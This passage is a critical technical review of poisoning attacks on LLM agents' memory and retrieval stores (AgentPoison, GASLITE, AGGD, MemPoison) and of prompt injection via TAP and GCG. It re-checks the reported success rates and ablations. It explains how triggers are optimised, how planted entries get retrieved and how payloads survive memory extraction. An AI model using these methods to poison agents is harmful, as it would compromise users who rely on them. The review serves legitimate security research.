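AgentPoison had the highest retrieval success in all twelve combinations and the highest end-to-end success in eleven. The exception was EHRAgent with Llama 3 and the contrastive retriever, where corpus poisoning reached 72.1% and AgentPoison 65.6%.

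AgentPoison's lead over GCG on the driving agent, 80.0% against 18.5%, is weak evidence that its search method is better. Chen and colleagues optimised GCG only on the target generation loss, so its gradient pushed the trigger towards the malicious output but did nothing to get the poisoned entries retrieved. When retrieval succeeded on this agent, GCG produced the target action more often than AgentPoison (76.1% against 68.5%). A fair comparison of the two search methods would use the same loss for both.

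Corpus poisoning is a closer comparison because it also targets retrieval, and on EHRAgent it came within two points of AgentPoison. However, it lowered the question-answering agent's accuracy on plain queries from 66.7% to 55.6%, while AgentPoison lowered it only to 65.7%. The uniqueness loss should produce this difference, since it keeps the poisoned entries away from plain queries.

The end-to-end results are harder to interpret. With GCG, every entry EHRAgent retrieved was poisoned in only 9.4% of cases, yet 45.8% of cases ended in the attacker's outcome, so that outcome did not always require successful retrieval. The strict retrieval rule may explain part of the gap, because an agent may follow a poisoned entry even when it also retrieves a benign one.

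On EHRAgent with Llama 3 and the contrastive retriever, AgentPoison achieved 100% retrieval. The agent stated the target action in 21.5% of cases, but 65.6% ended with the deletion command. The agent must often have issued the command without first stating the intention that Chen and colleagues counted as the target action. BadChain also led to the deletion command in 65.6% of cases, although its retrieval rate was 31.1%.

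AgentPoison also reports no end-to-end rate for unattacked agents. Before any attack, the question-answering agent with the contrastive retriever got 33.3% of its answers wrong using GPT-3.5 and 52.5% wrong using Llama 3. If ordinary wrong answers count towards the attacker's outcome, AgentPoison's end-to-end rates of 58.6% and 72.3% are increases of about 25 and 20 percentage points.

### The headline claims

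Chen, Xiang and colleagues claim an average attack success rate of at least 80% on each agent, a loss of benign performance of at most 1%, and a poison rate below 0.1%, both in the abstract of *AgentPoison* (2024) and on its project page. The next table averages the published results over the four combinations for each agent.

| | Agent-Driver | ReAct on StrategyQA | EHRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success | 81.2% | 63.8% | 98.4% |
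| End-to-end attack success | 57.5% | 68.5% | 61.6% |
| Change in accuracy on plain queries | −0.4 points | −1.8 points | +2.0 points |
| Poisoned share of the store | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.29% |

The 80% figure is a retrieval rate. Averaged over all twelve combinations, retrieval success was 81.2%, and the attack had a real effect on the agent's environment in 62.6% of cases. The claim of 80% "on each agent" is wrong even for retrieval, since the question-answering agent never got above 66.7%. EHRAgent's poison rate, 2 entries in 700, is almost three times the stated limit. Only Agent-Driver meets all three claims, and only if success means retrieval.

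Chen and colleagues report that the attack lowers benign accuracy by 0.74 points on average. This matches their table if the four combinations of agent, model and retriever where accuracy rose count as zero. With those gains included, the mean loss is 0.03 points. The gains are probably noise, because nothing in the attack should make an agent more accurate. The largest loss was 4.0 points, for the question-answering agent with Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever.

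According to the project page, the attack also has a success rate of at least 60% with a single poisoned entry and a one-token trigger, but the published tests varied the number of entries and the trigger's length separately.

### Removing one loss at a time

Chen and colleagues tested what each loss contributes by repeating the attack with one loss removed at a time, again using GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever. Each cell shows retrieval success, then end-to-end attack success, in per cent.

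| Version | Agent-Driver | ReAct on StrategyQA | EHRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 80.0 / 56.8 | 65.5 / 58.6 | 98.9 / 58.3 |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4 / 51.0 | 25.5 / 42.0 | 65.6 / 37.7 |
| Without compactness | 63.0 / 54.0 | 38.6 / 47.0 | 82.0 / 59.0 |
| Without target generation | 81.3 / 55.1 | 57.1 / 45.9 | 90.2 / 83.6 |
| Without coherence | 83.5 / 57.7 | 67.7 / 52.8 | 95.4 / 70.5 |

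Removing either of the two geometric losses, uniqueness or compactness, lowered retrieval on every agent, and removing uniqueness lowered it most. Chen and colleagues write that accuracy on plain queries is more sensitive to compactness, but in their results it fell more without uniqueness (by 3.3, 8.6 and 7.3 points on the three agents) than without compactness (by 1.0, 2.9 and 0.4 points).

The evidence for the target generation loss is mixed. It raised end-to-end success by 12.7 points on the question-answering agent and made little difference on the driving agent. On EHRAgent, dropping it raised end-to-end success from 58.3% to 83.6%, even though retrieval and the rate of the target action both fell slightly. Chen and colleagues discuss the other three losses in the ablation but not this result. If the constraint had lowered success by excluding good triggers from the search, removing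 it should also have improved retrieval, which it did not.

Chance may have played a part. The table has no error bars, and random seeds made a large difference in some of the corpus-poisoning runs that Li and colleagues repeated. The number of test cases is also unclear. It can't be 100 for the 83.6% figure, because 100 cases would give a whole percentage. The retrieval, end-to-end and accuracy figures for this version all fit 61 cases (55, 51 and 46 of them), but the full attack's figures do not. A gap of 25 points is too wide to result from having only 61 test cases, but triggers from two separate searches could easily differ by chance.

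The coherence constraint exists mainly to get triggers past filters that detect unnatural text. Removing it slightly improved retrieval on two agents but raised the GPT-2 perplexity of triggered queries on all three, from 14.8 to 36.6 on the driving agent and from 505 to 955 on EHRAgent. EHRAgent's perplexity was high even with the constraint, so a trigger of only two tokens can still leave a query unnatural by this measure.

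### Changed triggers and other embedding models

Chen and colleagues tested how retrieval changes when the trigger in the query is slightly altered but the poisoned entries stay the same. On the driving agent, retrieval fell from 80.0% to 46.9% when they inserted three random letters, to 78.4% with an inserted word, and to 66.0% when GPT-3.5 rephrased the trigger. They attribute the weakness to inserted letters to how the encoder splits text, since a few stray letters can change more than three tokens.

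On the question-answering agent, the same changes *raised* retrieval from 65.5% to between 84.9% and 92.9%. An altered trigger has no obvious advantage over an exact copy of the trigger in the stored key, so either the two experiments used different settings or the results vary widely between runs. The tests also rely on the store keeping each entry word for word. With memory extraction, the agent may discard the trigger or store it apart from the malicious content, as Wang and colleagues found.

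AgentPoison's most demanding technical assumption is that the attacker has white-box access to the victim's embedding model, so Chen and colleagues tested whether a trigger optimised on one model works on another. They used five open retrievers (DPR, ANCE, BGE, REALM and ORQA) and OpenAI's closed model text-embedding-ada-002, which served only as a target. They report that triggers generally transferred well, and better between retrievers with the same type of training.

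This contrasts with corpus poisoning, where Zhong and colleagues found almost no transfer. Chen and colleagues suggest that a region far from ordinary queries in one model's embedding space is likely to be far from them in another's, if the two models learned from similar data. A simpler reason may also be that the trigger appears in both the query and the poisoned key. The two texts therefore share words whichever encoder the victim uses, and encoders tend to place texts with shared words closer together. A corpus-poisoning passage lacks this advantage because it has to match queries that the attacker doesn't alter.

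Later retrieval attacks that do not alter the query transfer less well or less evenly between embedding models. In *POISONCRAFT* (2025), planted texts were retrieved less successfully on unfamiliar embedding models, including three from OpenAI, though they still did better than corpus poisoning. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that text optimised on a small Qwen embedding model achieved only 10% retrieval on an OpenAI model, while text optimised with OpenAI's embeddings averaged 74% across the eight models tested and exceeded 60% on all but Contriever. An attacker's success may therefore depend on which surrogate model they choose.

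## 2024 to 2026: why the search gets stuck, and how much gradients help

AgentPoison's search changes one token of the trigger at a time and keeps a change only if the loss does not rise. Corpus poisoning works in much the same way. Such a search can stop well short of the best text, and since 2024 researchers have looked for the reasons and tried several fixes. Their experiments also give some idea of how much the gradient helps these attacks compared with trying many words.

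### A local optimum with two tokens

A local optimum is a token sequence that the search can't improve with any allowed move, even though a better sequence exists. One can occur even when the sequence has only two positions and two possible tokens, A and B.

| Sequence | Loss |
|---|---|
| AA | 1 |
| AB | 2 |
| BA | 2 |
| BB | 0 |

The search can swap the second token of AA to get AB or the first to get BA. Either swap raises the loss from 1 to 2, so the search rejects both and stays at AA. It never tries BB, the best sequence, because that requires changing both tokens at once. Something similar can happen in a real trigger when two tokens help only in combination, like the two halves of a name.

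A search that could change both tokens together would go straight to BB. That takes little computation here but a lot in practice, because a 30-token passage with 975,000 possible single swaps has about 460 billion ways to change two tokens at once.

The other way out is to accept a worse sequence temporarily. GCG can do this by moving from AA to AB or BA, and from either of those a single swap leads to BB. But GCG also moves away from good sequences, so the attacker has to record the best one found so far.

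### Stalls that come from the shortlist

A search can also stall where a single swap would still help, simply because it never tests that swap. If none of HotFlip's shortlisted tokens helps at the chosen position, the passage stays the same, and the next time the search picks that position it tests the same tokens again. Su and colleagues point out that once every position has failed, the search goes round in circles until it runs out of steps. (Zhong and colleagues draw a new batch of queries at each step, which changes the gradient slightly, so their shortlists would not be quite identical.)

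Su and colleagues' fix, Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD), spreads the same number of candidates over all positions. With 30 tokens and 150 candidates, HotFlip tests the top 150 tokens at one position, while AGGD tests the top five at every position. If none of these lowers the loss, AGGD tests the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at each position, and so on. Once a candidate lowers the loss, it starts again from the top five.

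AGGD finds better candidates than HotFlip. In 400 trials on Contriever, AGGD's set contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, and HotFlip's less than 13%. The effect on the attack varied much more. The table shows the percentage of test queries from Natural Questions for which a single planted passage reached the top 20, averaged over four runs. The last column is for a search that picks candidates at random, without a gradient.

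| Retriever | AGGD | HotFlip | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 92.5 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Contriever-MS | 63.5 | 58.4 | 32.5 |
| ANCE | 80.9 | 65.7 | 31.0 |
| DPR-mul | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| DPR-nq | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

These tests used only 10,000 passages from the corpus, which is probably the main reason HotFlip reached 65.7% on ANCE here but 1% in the full collection of 2.7 million.

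AGGD gained 15 points over HotFlip on the ANCE retriever, and 17 points when the queries came from MS MARCO. Elsewhere the gains were about five points or less, and HotFlip did slightly better on DPR-nq with MS MARCO queries. Su and colleagues also replaced HotFlip with AGGD in PoisonedRAG, an attack on question-answering systems that retrieve documents. This changed the share of questions that got the attacker's chosen wrong answer by at most five points, and HotFlip's texts were already retrieved so reliably that AGGD had little room to improve.

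AGGD doesn't solve the two-token example, because it would test B at both positions, reject it each time and run out of candidates. Its results still vary from run to run. On Contriever-MS with MS MARCO queries, it averaged 24.4% with a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

### GASLITE's three changes

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, set out to find how badly an embedding-based search engine can fail. Their attacker has white-box access to the encoder but cannot read the corpus. Each planted passage starts with a fixed message, and the attacker optimises the 100 tokens after it to bring the passage's embedding close to the mean embedding of the target queries. Their method, GASLITE, repeats these steps for 100 rounds:

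1. Make 50 copies of the current text, each with one random token replaced, and average the gradients of the copies at each position.
2. Pick 20 positions at random.
3. At one of them, shortlist the 128 most promising tokens. Discard any candidate whose tokens would change when written out as text and read back in. Keep the best of the rest, or the current token if nothing beats it.
4. Move to the next of the 20 positions with that change in place, until all are done.

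A GASLITE run can therefore make up to 2,000 substitutions with about 256,000 evaluations. GCG uses about as many evaluations in its usual 500 steps but makes at most 500 substitutions. However, GASLITE computes 5,000 gradients, compared with 500 for GCG.

Ben-Tov and Sharif removed one change at a time from an attack on the encoder E5, with one planted passage and queries about Harry Potter. Success means the passage reached the top ten. Each row averages five runs.

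| Version | Cosine with target | Success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GASLITE | 0.975 | 84.6% | 1.9 points |
| One position per round | 0.973 | 80.7% | 2.9 points |
| No check on written-out tokens | 0.971 | 74.4% | 6.8 points |
| No gradient averaging | 0.966 | 71.2% | 5.0 points |

They describe the losses as 5–16% of the full method's success, which is 4 to 13 percentage points. The evidence comes from one topic and one encoder, and they measured success on the same queries that guided the search. They did only five runs, and the four-point loss for multiple positions is not much larger than the variation between runs.

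The two-token example helps to explain what averaging does. Let x be 0 if the first token is A and 1 if it is B, and let y do the same for the second token. The formula

L = 1 + x + y − 3xy

reproduces all four losses. The slope in x is 1 − 3y. At AA this is 1, so the gradient advises against putting B first. At the neighbours AB and BA the slopes are −2 and 1, which average −0.5, so the averaged gradient favours B and puts it on the shortlist. GASLITE then computes the true loss of BA, finds that it is 2, and keeps AA. Averaging gives the search better candidates, but GASLITE still tests its substitutions one by one and refuses any that make things worse, so it cannot leave this local optimum either.

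### Tokens that change when written down

The check on written-out tokens deals with a separate problem. The search works on tokens, but an attacker usually plants text, which the encoder may split into different tokens. For example, if the search puts the token "ais" before the token "le", the written text is "aisle". The encoder may treat that as one token with a quite different vector, in which case it receives an input that the search never scored.

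Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this badly weakened the corpus-poisoning attack of Zhong and colleagues. When the attack targeted a single known query, it did worse than simply appending the query to the message on three of nine encoders. On E5, it reached the top ten for 35% of queries, compared with 59% for the appended query. They attribute this mainly to tokens that changed. Zhong and colleagues had assumed control over the tokens, so their published rates may be too high for an attacker who can only submit text.

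The same thing can happen inside an agent's prompt, where neighbouring text can also affect how the model splits words into tokens. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) therefore rejected any candidate whose tokens changed when its text was tokenized again. They also allowed only printable ASCII characters, so that the text would survive processing by the agent's software.

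### How well GASLITE works

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared GASLITE with two other search methods, GCG and ARCA, giving each method 4,000 seconds and the same score to optimise. This is fairer than AgentPoison's comparison, in which GCG optimised a different loss. GASLITE reached the highest similarity and varied least between runs.

When the attack targeted a single known query, its passage ranked first in a corpus of 8.8 million passages for all 50 test queries on all nine encoders. When it used ten passages to target unseen queries about a concept, such as vaccines or mortgages, it reached the top ten for more than 60% of queries on average. The figure was 16% for Zhong and colleagues' attack and 1% for passages filled with sample queries.

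Part of GASLITE's advantage is speed. Ben-Tov and Sharif got 71.2% success after removing gradient averaging, but only 7.2% when they also scored each query separately instead of comparing the passage with the mean of the queries. The two ways of scoring are mathematically equivalent for cosine similarity, so scoring queries separately probably did worse because it is slower and got through less of the search. They note that they had tuned their code for the mean, which exaggerates the difference.

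The passages also worked in a real application, OpenWebUI, with the Harry Potter books as its document store. Ben-Tov and Sharif reused ten passages they had optimised on web-search queries. The software cut the books into chunks, often mixing planted text with ordinary text, but it still retrieved planted text for 13 of 20 questions, and seven answers turned negative about Harry. With the attacker's message alone, it retrieved planted text for one question, and no answer turned negative.

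### Direction and distance

HotFlip's estimate mixes two things together. A token can get a good score because it lies in the direction that lowers the loss, or just because it is a long way off. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, separate the two. For a current token u and a possible replacement v, let Δ = w_v − w_u be the step between their vectors. Their method first ranks the tokens by

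cos(−g, Δ) = −g · Δ / (‖g‖ ‖Δ‖),

where g is the gradient, and keeps the best 256. It then samples from these, favouring tokens with a large −g · Δ, which is the predicted drop in the loss.

In the earlier invented example, the current token was at (0, 0) and the gradient was (1, −0.5). HotFlip's estimate would rank a token at (−3, −2) above one at (−1, 0), even though the first would raise the loss and the second would lower it. Their cosines are 0.50 and 0.89, so ranking by direction puts the better token first. But the token that caused the problem in that example, at (−3, 2), has a cosine of 0.99. It lies in almost exactly the right direction but is too far away. Xu and colleagues' method would keep it and then favour it for its large predicted drop, so the search still has to check the true loss.

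Xu and colleagues tested their method only on jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce content it has been trained to refuse. Ranking by direction raised success from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of iterations from 702 to 620. All the rates in this comparison are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test on 20 requests. In that case, ranking by direction succeeded on two more requests. Changing the loss to penalise refusals, and dropping a template that had the model admit its answer was harmful, raised success to 100% and cut the iterations to 261. The attacker's objective therefore mattered much more than the method of ranking tokens. It is still unknown whether ranking by direction would help in an attack on retrieval.

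### Points that no text reaches

Even a perfect search can only choose among real strings. Text embedding space is called sparse because it is continuous but each string produces only one point in it, so the reachable points are scattered. As a rough illustration, dividing each of 768 coordinates into ten intervals gives 10^768 cells, while there are only about 10^135 passages of 30 tokens. Longer passages give the attacker more points to choose from, and GASLITE's similarity scores rose with length until about 200 tokens.

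To estimate how much this limits the attacker, Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how often a planted entry would reach the top ten if it could have the ideal embedding (the mean of its cluster of queries), even if no text produces that embedding. The table compares this rate with the rate for the text GASLITE found, using 100 planted passages and about 7,000 varied MS MARCO queries, for the five encoders that rank by cosine. The second column gives the average cosine between a query and an offensive statement chosen without regard to the query.

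| Encoder | Cosine of unrelated texts | Text found | Ideal embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 0.17 | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | 0.69 | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The cause of the measured gap between the last two columns is uncertain. There may be no string of that length with an embedding near the target, or GASLITE may have missed one. The fixed message at the start of each passage may also have kept the embedding away from the target.

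For single queries, GASLITE reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the target on E5, despite the fixed message. This may be because a query is itself a text, so at least one string is likely to have an embedding close to the query's, while the mean of many different queries may have no such string nearby. For queries about one concept, GASLITE also achieved most of the ideal embedding's success on every encoder, so the gap between GASLITE and the ideal matters most when the attacker targets many subjects at once.

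On MiniLM and aMPNet, a better search would hardly help with such varied queries, since even the ideal embedding reaches only about 1% of them. Moving an embedding towards one group of queries moves it away from another, which lowers the attack's success rate. With one passage on E5, GASLITE succeeded for every single known query but for only 43% of unseen queries about one concept.

Other goals can also conflict with similarity. On Contriever-MS, which ranks by inner product, Ben-Tov and Sharif penalised unusually long embeddings to make the attack passages harder to detect. The attack's success dropped sharply once the embedding length fell below 2, which is near the top of the range for ordinary passages.

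The effect of the starting text is less clear. In the earlier corpus-poisoning tests, results for some versions of the attack varied by about 20 points between random seeds. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif tried five kinds of starting text for GASLITE, from sentences written by GPT-2 to one repeated punctuation mark, average success stayed between 54% and 58%. A stronger search may depend less on its starting text, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove this. MemPoison, the attack by Wang and colleagues, makes the choice of starting text part of its method.

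### Crowded embedding spaces

If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine between two unrelated texts would be near zero, with a typical size of about 1/√768, or 0.04, in 768 dimensions. MiniLM and aMPNet come close to this, but on E5 the cosine between unrelated texts averages 0.69. An embedding space is called anisotropic when its embeddings crowd into a few directions like this.

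Ben-Tov and Sharif found that encoders with more crowded spaces were generally easier to attack. They suggest that an attacker needs more passages to cover queries that spread over a wider range of directions. The table partly fits this. MiniLM and aMPNet have the lowest cosines and were the hardest to attack, even with the ideal embedding, so some of the difference between encoders does not come from the search for words. However, Arctic was easier to attack than E5, although its unrelated texts are much less similar to each other. Five encoders are also too few to rule out chance, and they differ in training as well as geometry.

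A high average cosine alone does not explain the effect, because retrieval depends on rank. If crowding raised every cosine by the same amount, the order of the results would not change. Crowding helps the attacker only if the planted passage gains more than its competitors. This could happen if the queries themselves lie close together, so that one passage can be near many of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif report a correlation but leave open whether crowding is the cause. Training otherwise identical encoders with more or less crowded embeddings would test this directly.

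In a crowded space, tiny differences in similarity can also decide the ranking. In tests on E5, removing gradient averaging lowered the cosine similarity by only 0.009 but reduced success by 13 points.

### Searching without gradients

Su and colleagues' random-candidate search is a fairly direct test of what the gradient adds. It works like HotFlip, except that it draws its 150 candidates at random from the whole vocabulary.

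The gradient made a large difference on ANCE, where HotFlip reached 65.7% and random candidates reached 31.0%. The gap was much smaller on Contriever, at 91.1% against 80.2%. In a separate test, HotFlip with 30 candidates per step did as well as random search with 900, so the gradient reduced the number of evaluations needed by about 97%.

An attacker who uses random candidates needs only the embedding model's output for each one, which commercial services sell, and not white-box access. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* shows that this can be enough, since its most transferable text came from a search that used OpenAI's embeddings, for which outsiders can't compute gradients.

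Gradients have been less effective at steering an agent after it has read the planted text. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which needs no gradients. In TAP, one language model writes several versions of an instruction, another scores the agent's response from 1 to 10, and the first uses this feedback to improve the most promising versions. They tested both methods on 80 pairs of an ordinary user request and a malicious goal from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks, travel services and Slack channels where agents use tools. The attacker's text appeared in something the agent read, such as an email, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the malicious action.

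On the open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of cases and GCG in 24.1%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable optimisation in GCG with the compute they could reasonably use. But the two methods differ in much more than the gradient. TAP used GPT-5 to write its instructions and had access to the agent's responses, while GCG could only add tokens before and after a fixed statement of the goal. When other models wrote TAP's instructions, weaker ones wrote less effective instructions and those with strong safety training sometimes refused. The comparison is good evidence that a capable language model can beat GCG at this task, but unlike Su and colleagues' test, it doesn't isolate the value of the gradient.

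The two tasks also differ in how closely the attacker's score matches the desired result. In retrieval, the attacker raises a similarity score that directly determines the ranking, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that success rose with this score during the search. In the agent tests, GCG made the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the malicious request. Hofer and colleagues chose this target because it worked better than aiming at the exact tool call, but the agent then still had to call the right tool with the right details.

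Gradients are thus likely to help an attacker most in getting a planted memory entry retrieved, provided that the embedding model or a good surrogate is available. They offer less help against a closed language model. The text that Hofer and colleagues optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and even TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded in only about 5% of attempts.

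## 2026: triggers that survive memory extraction

An optimised trigger is useful only if the agent stores it. AgentPoison's attacker writes entries straight into the store, so the trigger in the stored key always matches the one in the later query. But many memory systems keep only what a language model extracts. According to *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026), Mem0's model receives a summary of the conversation and a window of recent messages, and picks out candidate memories. An attacker who can only supply text does not control what the model extracts.

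### How extraction breaks a trigger

Wang and colleagues, whose attack MemPoison is designed for such systems, describe three ways in which extraction defeats earlier triggers. The extractor may drop the trigger, because a few odd words unrelated to the rest of the message look like noise. It may keep the trigger but store it apart from the payload, the content that the attacker wants the agent to act on, so that a triggered query retrieves an entry with nothing harmful in it. Or it may reword the trigger, so that the stored entry no longer matches the query closely. (Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the name MemPoison for an unrelated benchmark.)

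To measure the damage, Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison so that its trigger and payload reach the agent through conversation. Each cell in the table gives injection, retrieval and end-to-end success. Injection succeeds when both trigger and payload end up in memory, and retrieval succeeds when the poisoned entry ranks first for a triggered query.

| Storage | Personal agent | Medical agent | Financial agent |
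|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 1.00 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 0.43 |
| A-Mem | 0.87 / 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.12 / 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.11 / 0.06 |
| LangMem | 0.63 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 0.57 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

End-to-end success falls from 0.72, 0.51 and 0.43 on verbatim storage to 0.02, 0.00 and 0.00 on Mem0. The attack fails at different stages on Mem0 and LangMem. With Mem0, the medical and financial agents hardly ever stored both parts. LangMem stored both in about half to four-fifths of attempts, but triggered queries almost never retrieved the poisoned entry. This is consistent with LangMem splitting the two parts or rewording the trigger, but Wang and colleagues do not count how often each happened.

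When the researchers planted the payload without a trigger, Mem0 stored it in at least 97% of attempts on every agent, but the test queries never retrieved it. MINJA, which uses chains of reasoning instead of an optimised trigger, also did poorly. It reached at most 0.14 on Mem0, where the extractor may keep only some steps of a chain.

Other researchers have found that extraction interferes with planted text, though to a lesser extent. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) appended a malicious instruction to a tool's output and then ran the agent through a series of further tasks. Mem0 stored at least a fragment of the instruction in 60.75% of runs, compared with 98–99% for the other four systems tested. Yang and colleagues suggest that Mem0's extraction of facts may be the reason. A-Mem was one of the other four, which seems to conflict with its low injection rates in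 the table, but Yang and colleagues count any stored fragment, whereas Wang and colleagues require both trigger and payload.

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested four attacks that include wording related to the expected queries. On average across four memory systems, retrieval succeeded in 93.1% of cases when the planted text went directly into the store and in 77.9% after the memory system had processed it. This drop is much smaller than AgentPoison's, probably because paraphrasing preserves a text's topic better than it preserves an exact sequence of tokens.

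Zang and colleagues also found that tuning the text for retrieval lowered the share of cases in which the malicious content reached memory, from 59.4% to 47.3%. An attacker who optimises only for retrieval can't assume that the text will survive extraction.

### Linking the trigger to the payload

To prevent the extractor from dropping the trigger or splitting it from the payload, MemPoison puts both into one statement in which each depends on the other. Wang and colleagues call this a semantic relational bridge and have GPT-4 write it. If the payload makes no sense without the trigger, an extractor that keeps the payload should be more likely to keep the trigger in the same entry.

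Let T(x, s) be the statement that links trigger x to a text s. During the search, s is an ordinary text from a sample of B texts, s₁ to s_B. In the attack, s is the payload. The search minimizes three losses.

The *entity loss* is meant to stop rewording. Language models tend to copy names exactly when they summarise, so the attacker looks for a trigger that resembles the name of a place, person or organisation. A small model trained to label names in text, called a named entity recognition (NER) model, scores the resemblance:

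L_ent(x) = −(1 / (B|x|)) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yₜ = c | T(x, sᵢ))

Here |x| is the number of tokens in the trigger, and p(yₜ = c | T(x, sᵢ)) is the probability the NER model assigns to token t being part of a name of type c. If a three-token trigger gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 in one text, the loss for that text is about 0.34. Raising the middle value to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.14.

The *concentration loss* pulls the embeddings of texts with the trigger together:

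L_conc(x) = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖E(T(x, sᵢ)) − μ‖²

where E is the encoder and μ is the mean of the B embeddings. AgentPoison's compactness loss does the same job with plain distances. Squaring them puts more weight on texts that lie far from the rest.

The *isolation loss* keeps those embeddings away from benign entries, which the attacker represents by N cluster centres c₁ to c_N:

L_iso(x) = (1 / (BN)) Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖E(T(x, sᵢ)) − cₙ‖)

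A centre adds to the loss only if it is closer to the embedding than the margin δ. This corrects a weakness in AgentPoison's uniqueness loss, which rewards a large average distance even when one centre is very close. Suppose two benign centres are 12 units apart and δ is 5. Trigger X puts the embedding 1 unit from one centre and 13 from the other, while trigger Y puts it 6 units from both. X scores better on AgentPoison's loss because its average distance is 7 rather than 6, but Y scores better with the margin because neither centre is within 5 units.

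| | Trigger X | Trigger Y |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness loss (AgentPoison) | −7 | −6 |
| Isolation loss (MemPoison) | 2 | 0 |

The uniqueness loss favours X, while the isolation loss favours Y. The isolation loss also stops rewarding longer embeddings once they are outside the margin. However, a benign entry far from its cluster centre could still be close to the trigger, and neither loss would reflect this.

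### Gradients for names, trial and error for retrieval

The search uses HotFlip's estimate, but in an unusual place:

1. Have GPT-4 propose several plausible names with matching statements, and start from the name with the lowest entity loss.
2. At one position in the trigger, compute the gradient of the entity loss and shortlist the tokens with the largest predicted improvement.
3. Put each shortlisted token into the trigger, run the encoder on the resulting texts, and calculate βL_conc + γL_iso, where β and γ are weights.
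4. Keep the token with the lowest value, move on to the next position, and repeat the whole pass for a fixed number of rounds.

The gradient therefore passes only through the NER model. The search evaluates the two embedding losses by running the encoder forward, as in the gradient-free searches of the previous section. Wang and colleagues assume white-box access to a surrogate encoder, but their published algorithm needs only the encoder's output, so an attacker could run it with a commercial embedding service.

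MemPoison tests the shortlisted tokens only on the two embedding losses and never checks the estimate against the true entity loss, so the search doesn't confirm that the chosen token makes the trigger more like a name.

Wang and colleagues choose the starting name to avoid poor local optima and keep the trigger coherent. They do not compare it with a random start, and its influence may not last, since the first round can replace every token. The search takes the best token on each shortlist even if the current token was better. This lets it leave a local optimum, as GCG can, but the algorithm returns the last trigger rather than the best one it found.

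### Results on three memory systems

The tests used three agents: a personal assistant with conversations from LongMemEval, a medical agent with questions from MIRIAD, and a financial agent with company reports from FinQA. Each agent started with 2,000 benign entries in memory. The attacker planted one poisoned entry in a single turn of conversation, and the test queries were 100 held-out questions per agent. The cells again give injection, retrieval and end-to-end success.

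| Storage | Personal agent | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.94 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| A-Mem | 1.00 / 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.94 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.91 / 0.90 |
| LangMem | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Mem0 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.91 |

On Mem0, where AgentPoison failed almost completely, MemPoison succeeded on 95%, 94% and 91% of triggered queries, at most four percentage points lower than when memory stored text verbatim. LangMem was the hardest target. On the medical and financial agents, it stored nearly every statement, but retrieval ranked another entry first for about a fifth of triggered queries.

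Accuracy on plain queries stayed within four points of the unattacked agent's throughout. After 40 rounds of ordinary dialogue, in which the system merged, updated or forgot entries, end-to-end success on triggered queries was still between 0.90 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues report similarly stable retrieval when they added more benign entries.

With 100 queries, a measured rate of 0.95 could reflect a true rate from about 0.89 to 0.98, so the differences between the three agents on Mem0 could easily be chance. The gap between MemPoison and AgentPoison is far too large to be chance. But Wang and colleagues built MemPoison for these memory systems, whereas Chen and colleagues designed AgentPoison for attackers who can write to the store. The comparison shows that extraction defeats a trigger that wasn't designed to survive it, but it doesn't show which search method is better.

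The researchers optimised the trigger only on LongMemEval texts and reused it on the medical and financial agents. An attacker may therefore not need samples from the victim's field.

### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time. The results for the full method match those on Mem0.

| Version | Personal agent | Medical agent | Financial agent |
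|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.91 |
| No linking statement | 0.50 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| No entity loss | 0.88 / 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.92 / 0.65 / 0.62 |
| No concentration loss | 0.96 / 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.97 / 0.24 / 0.21 |
| No isolation loss | 0.98 / 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.33 / 0.32 |

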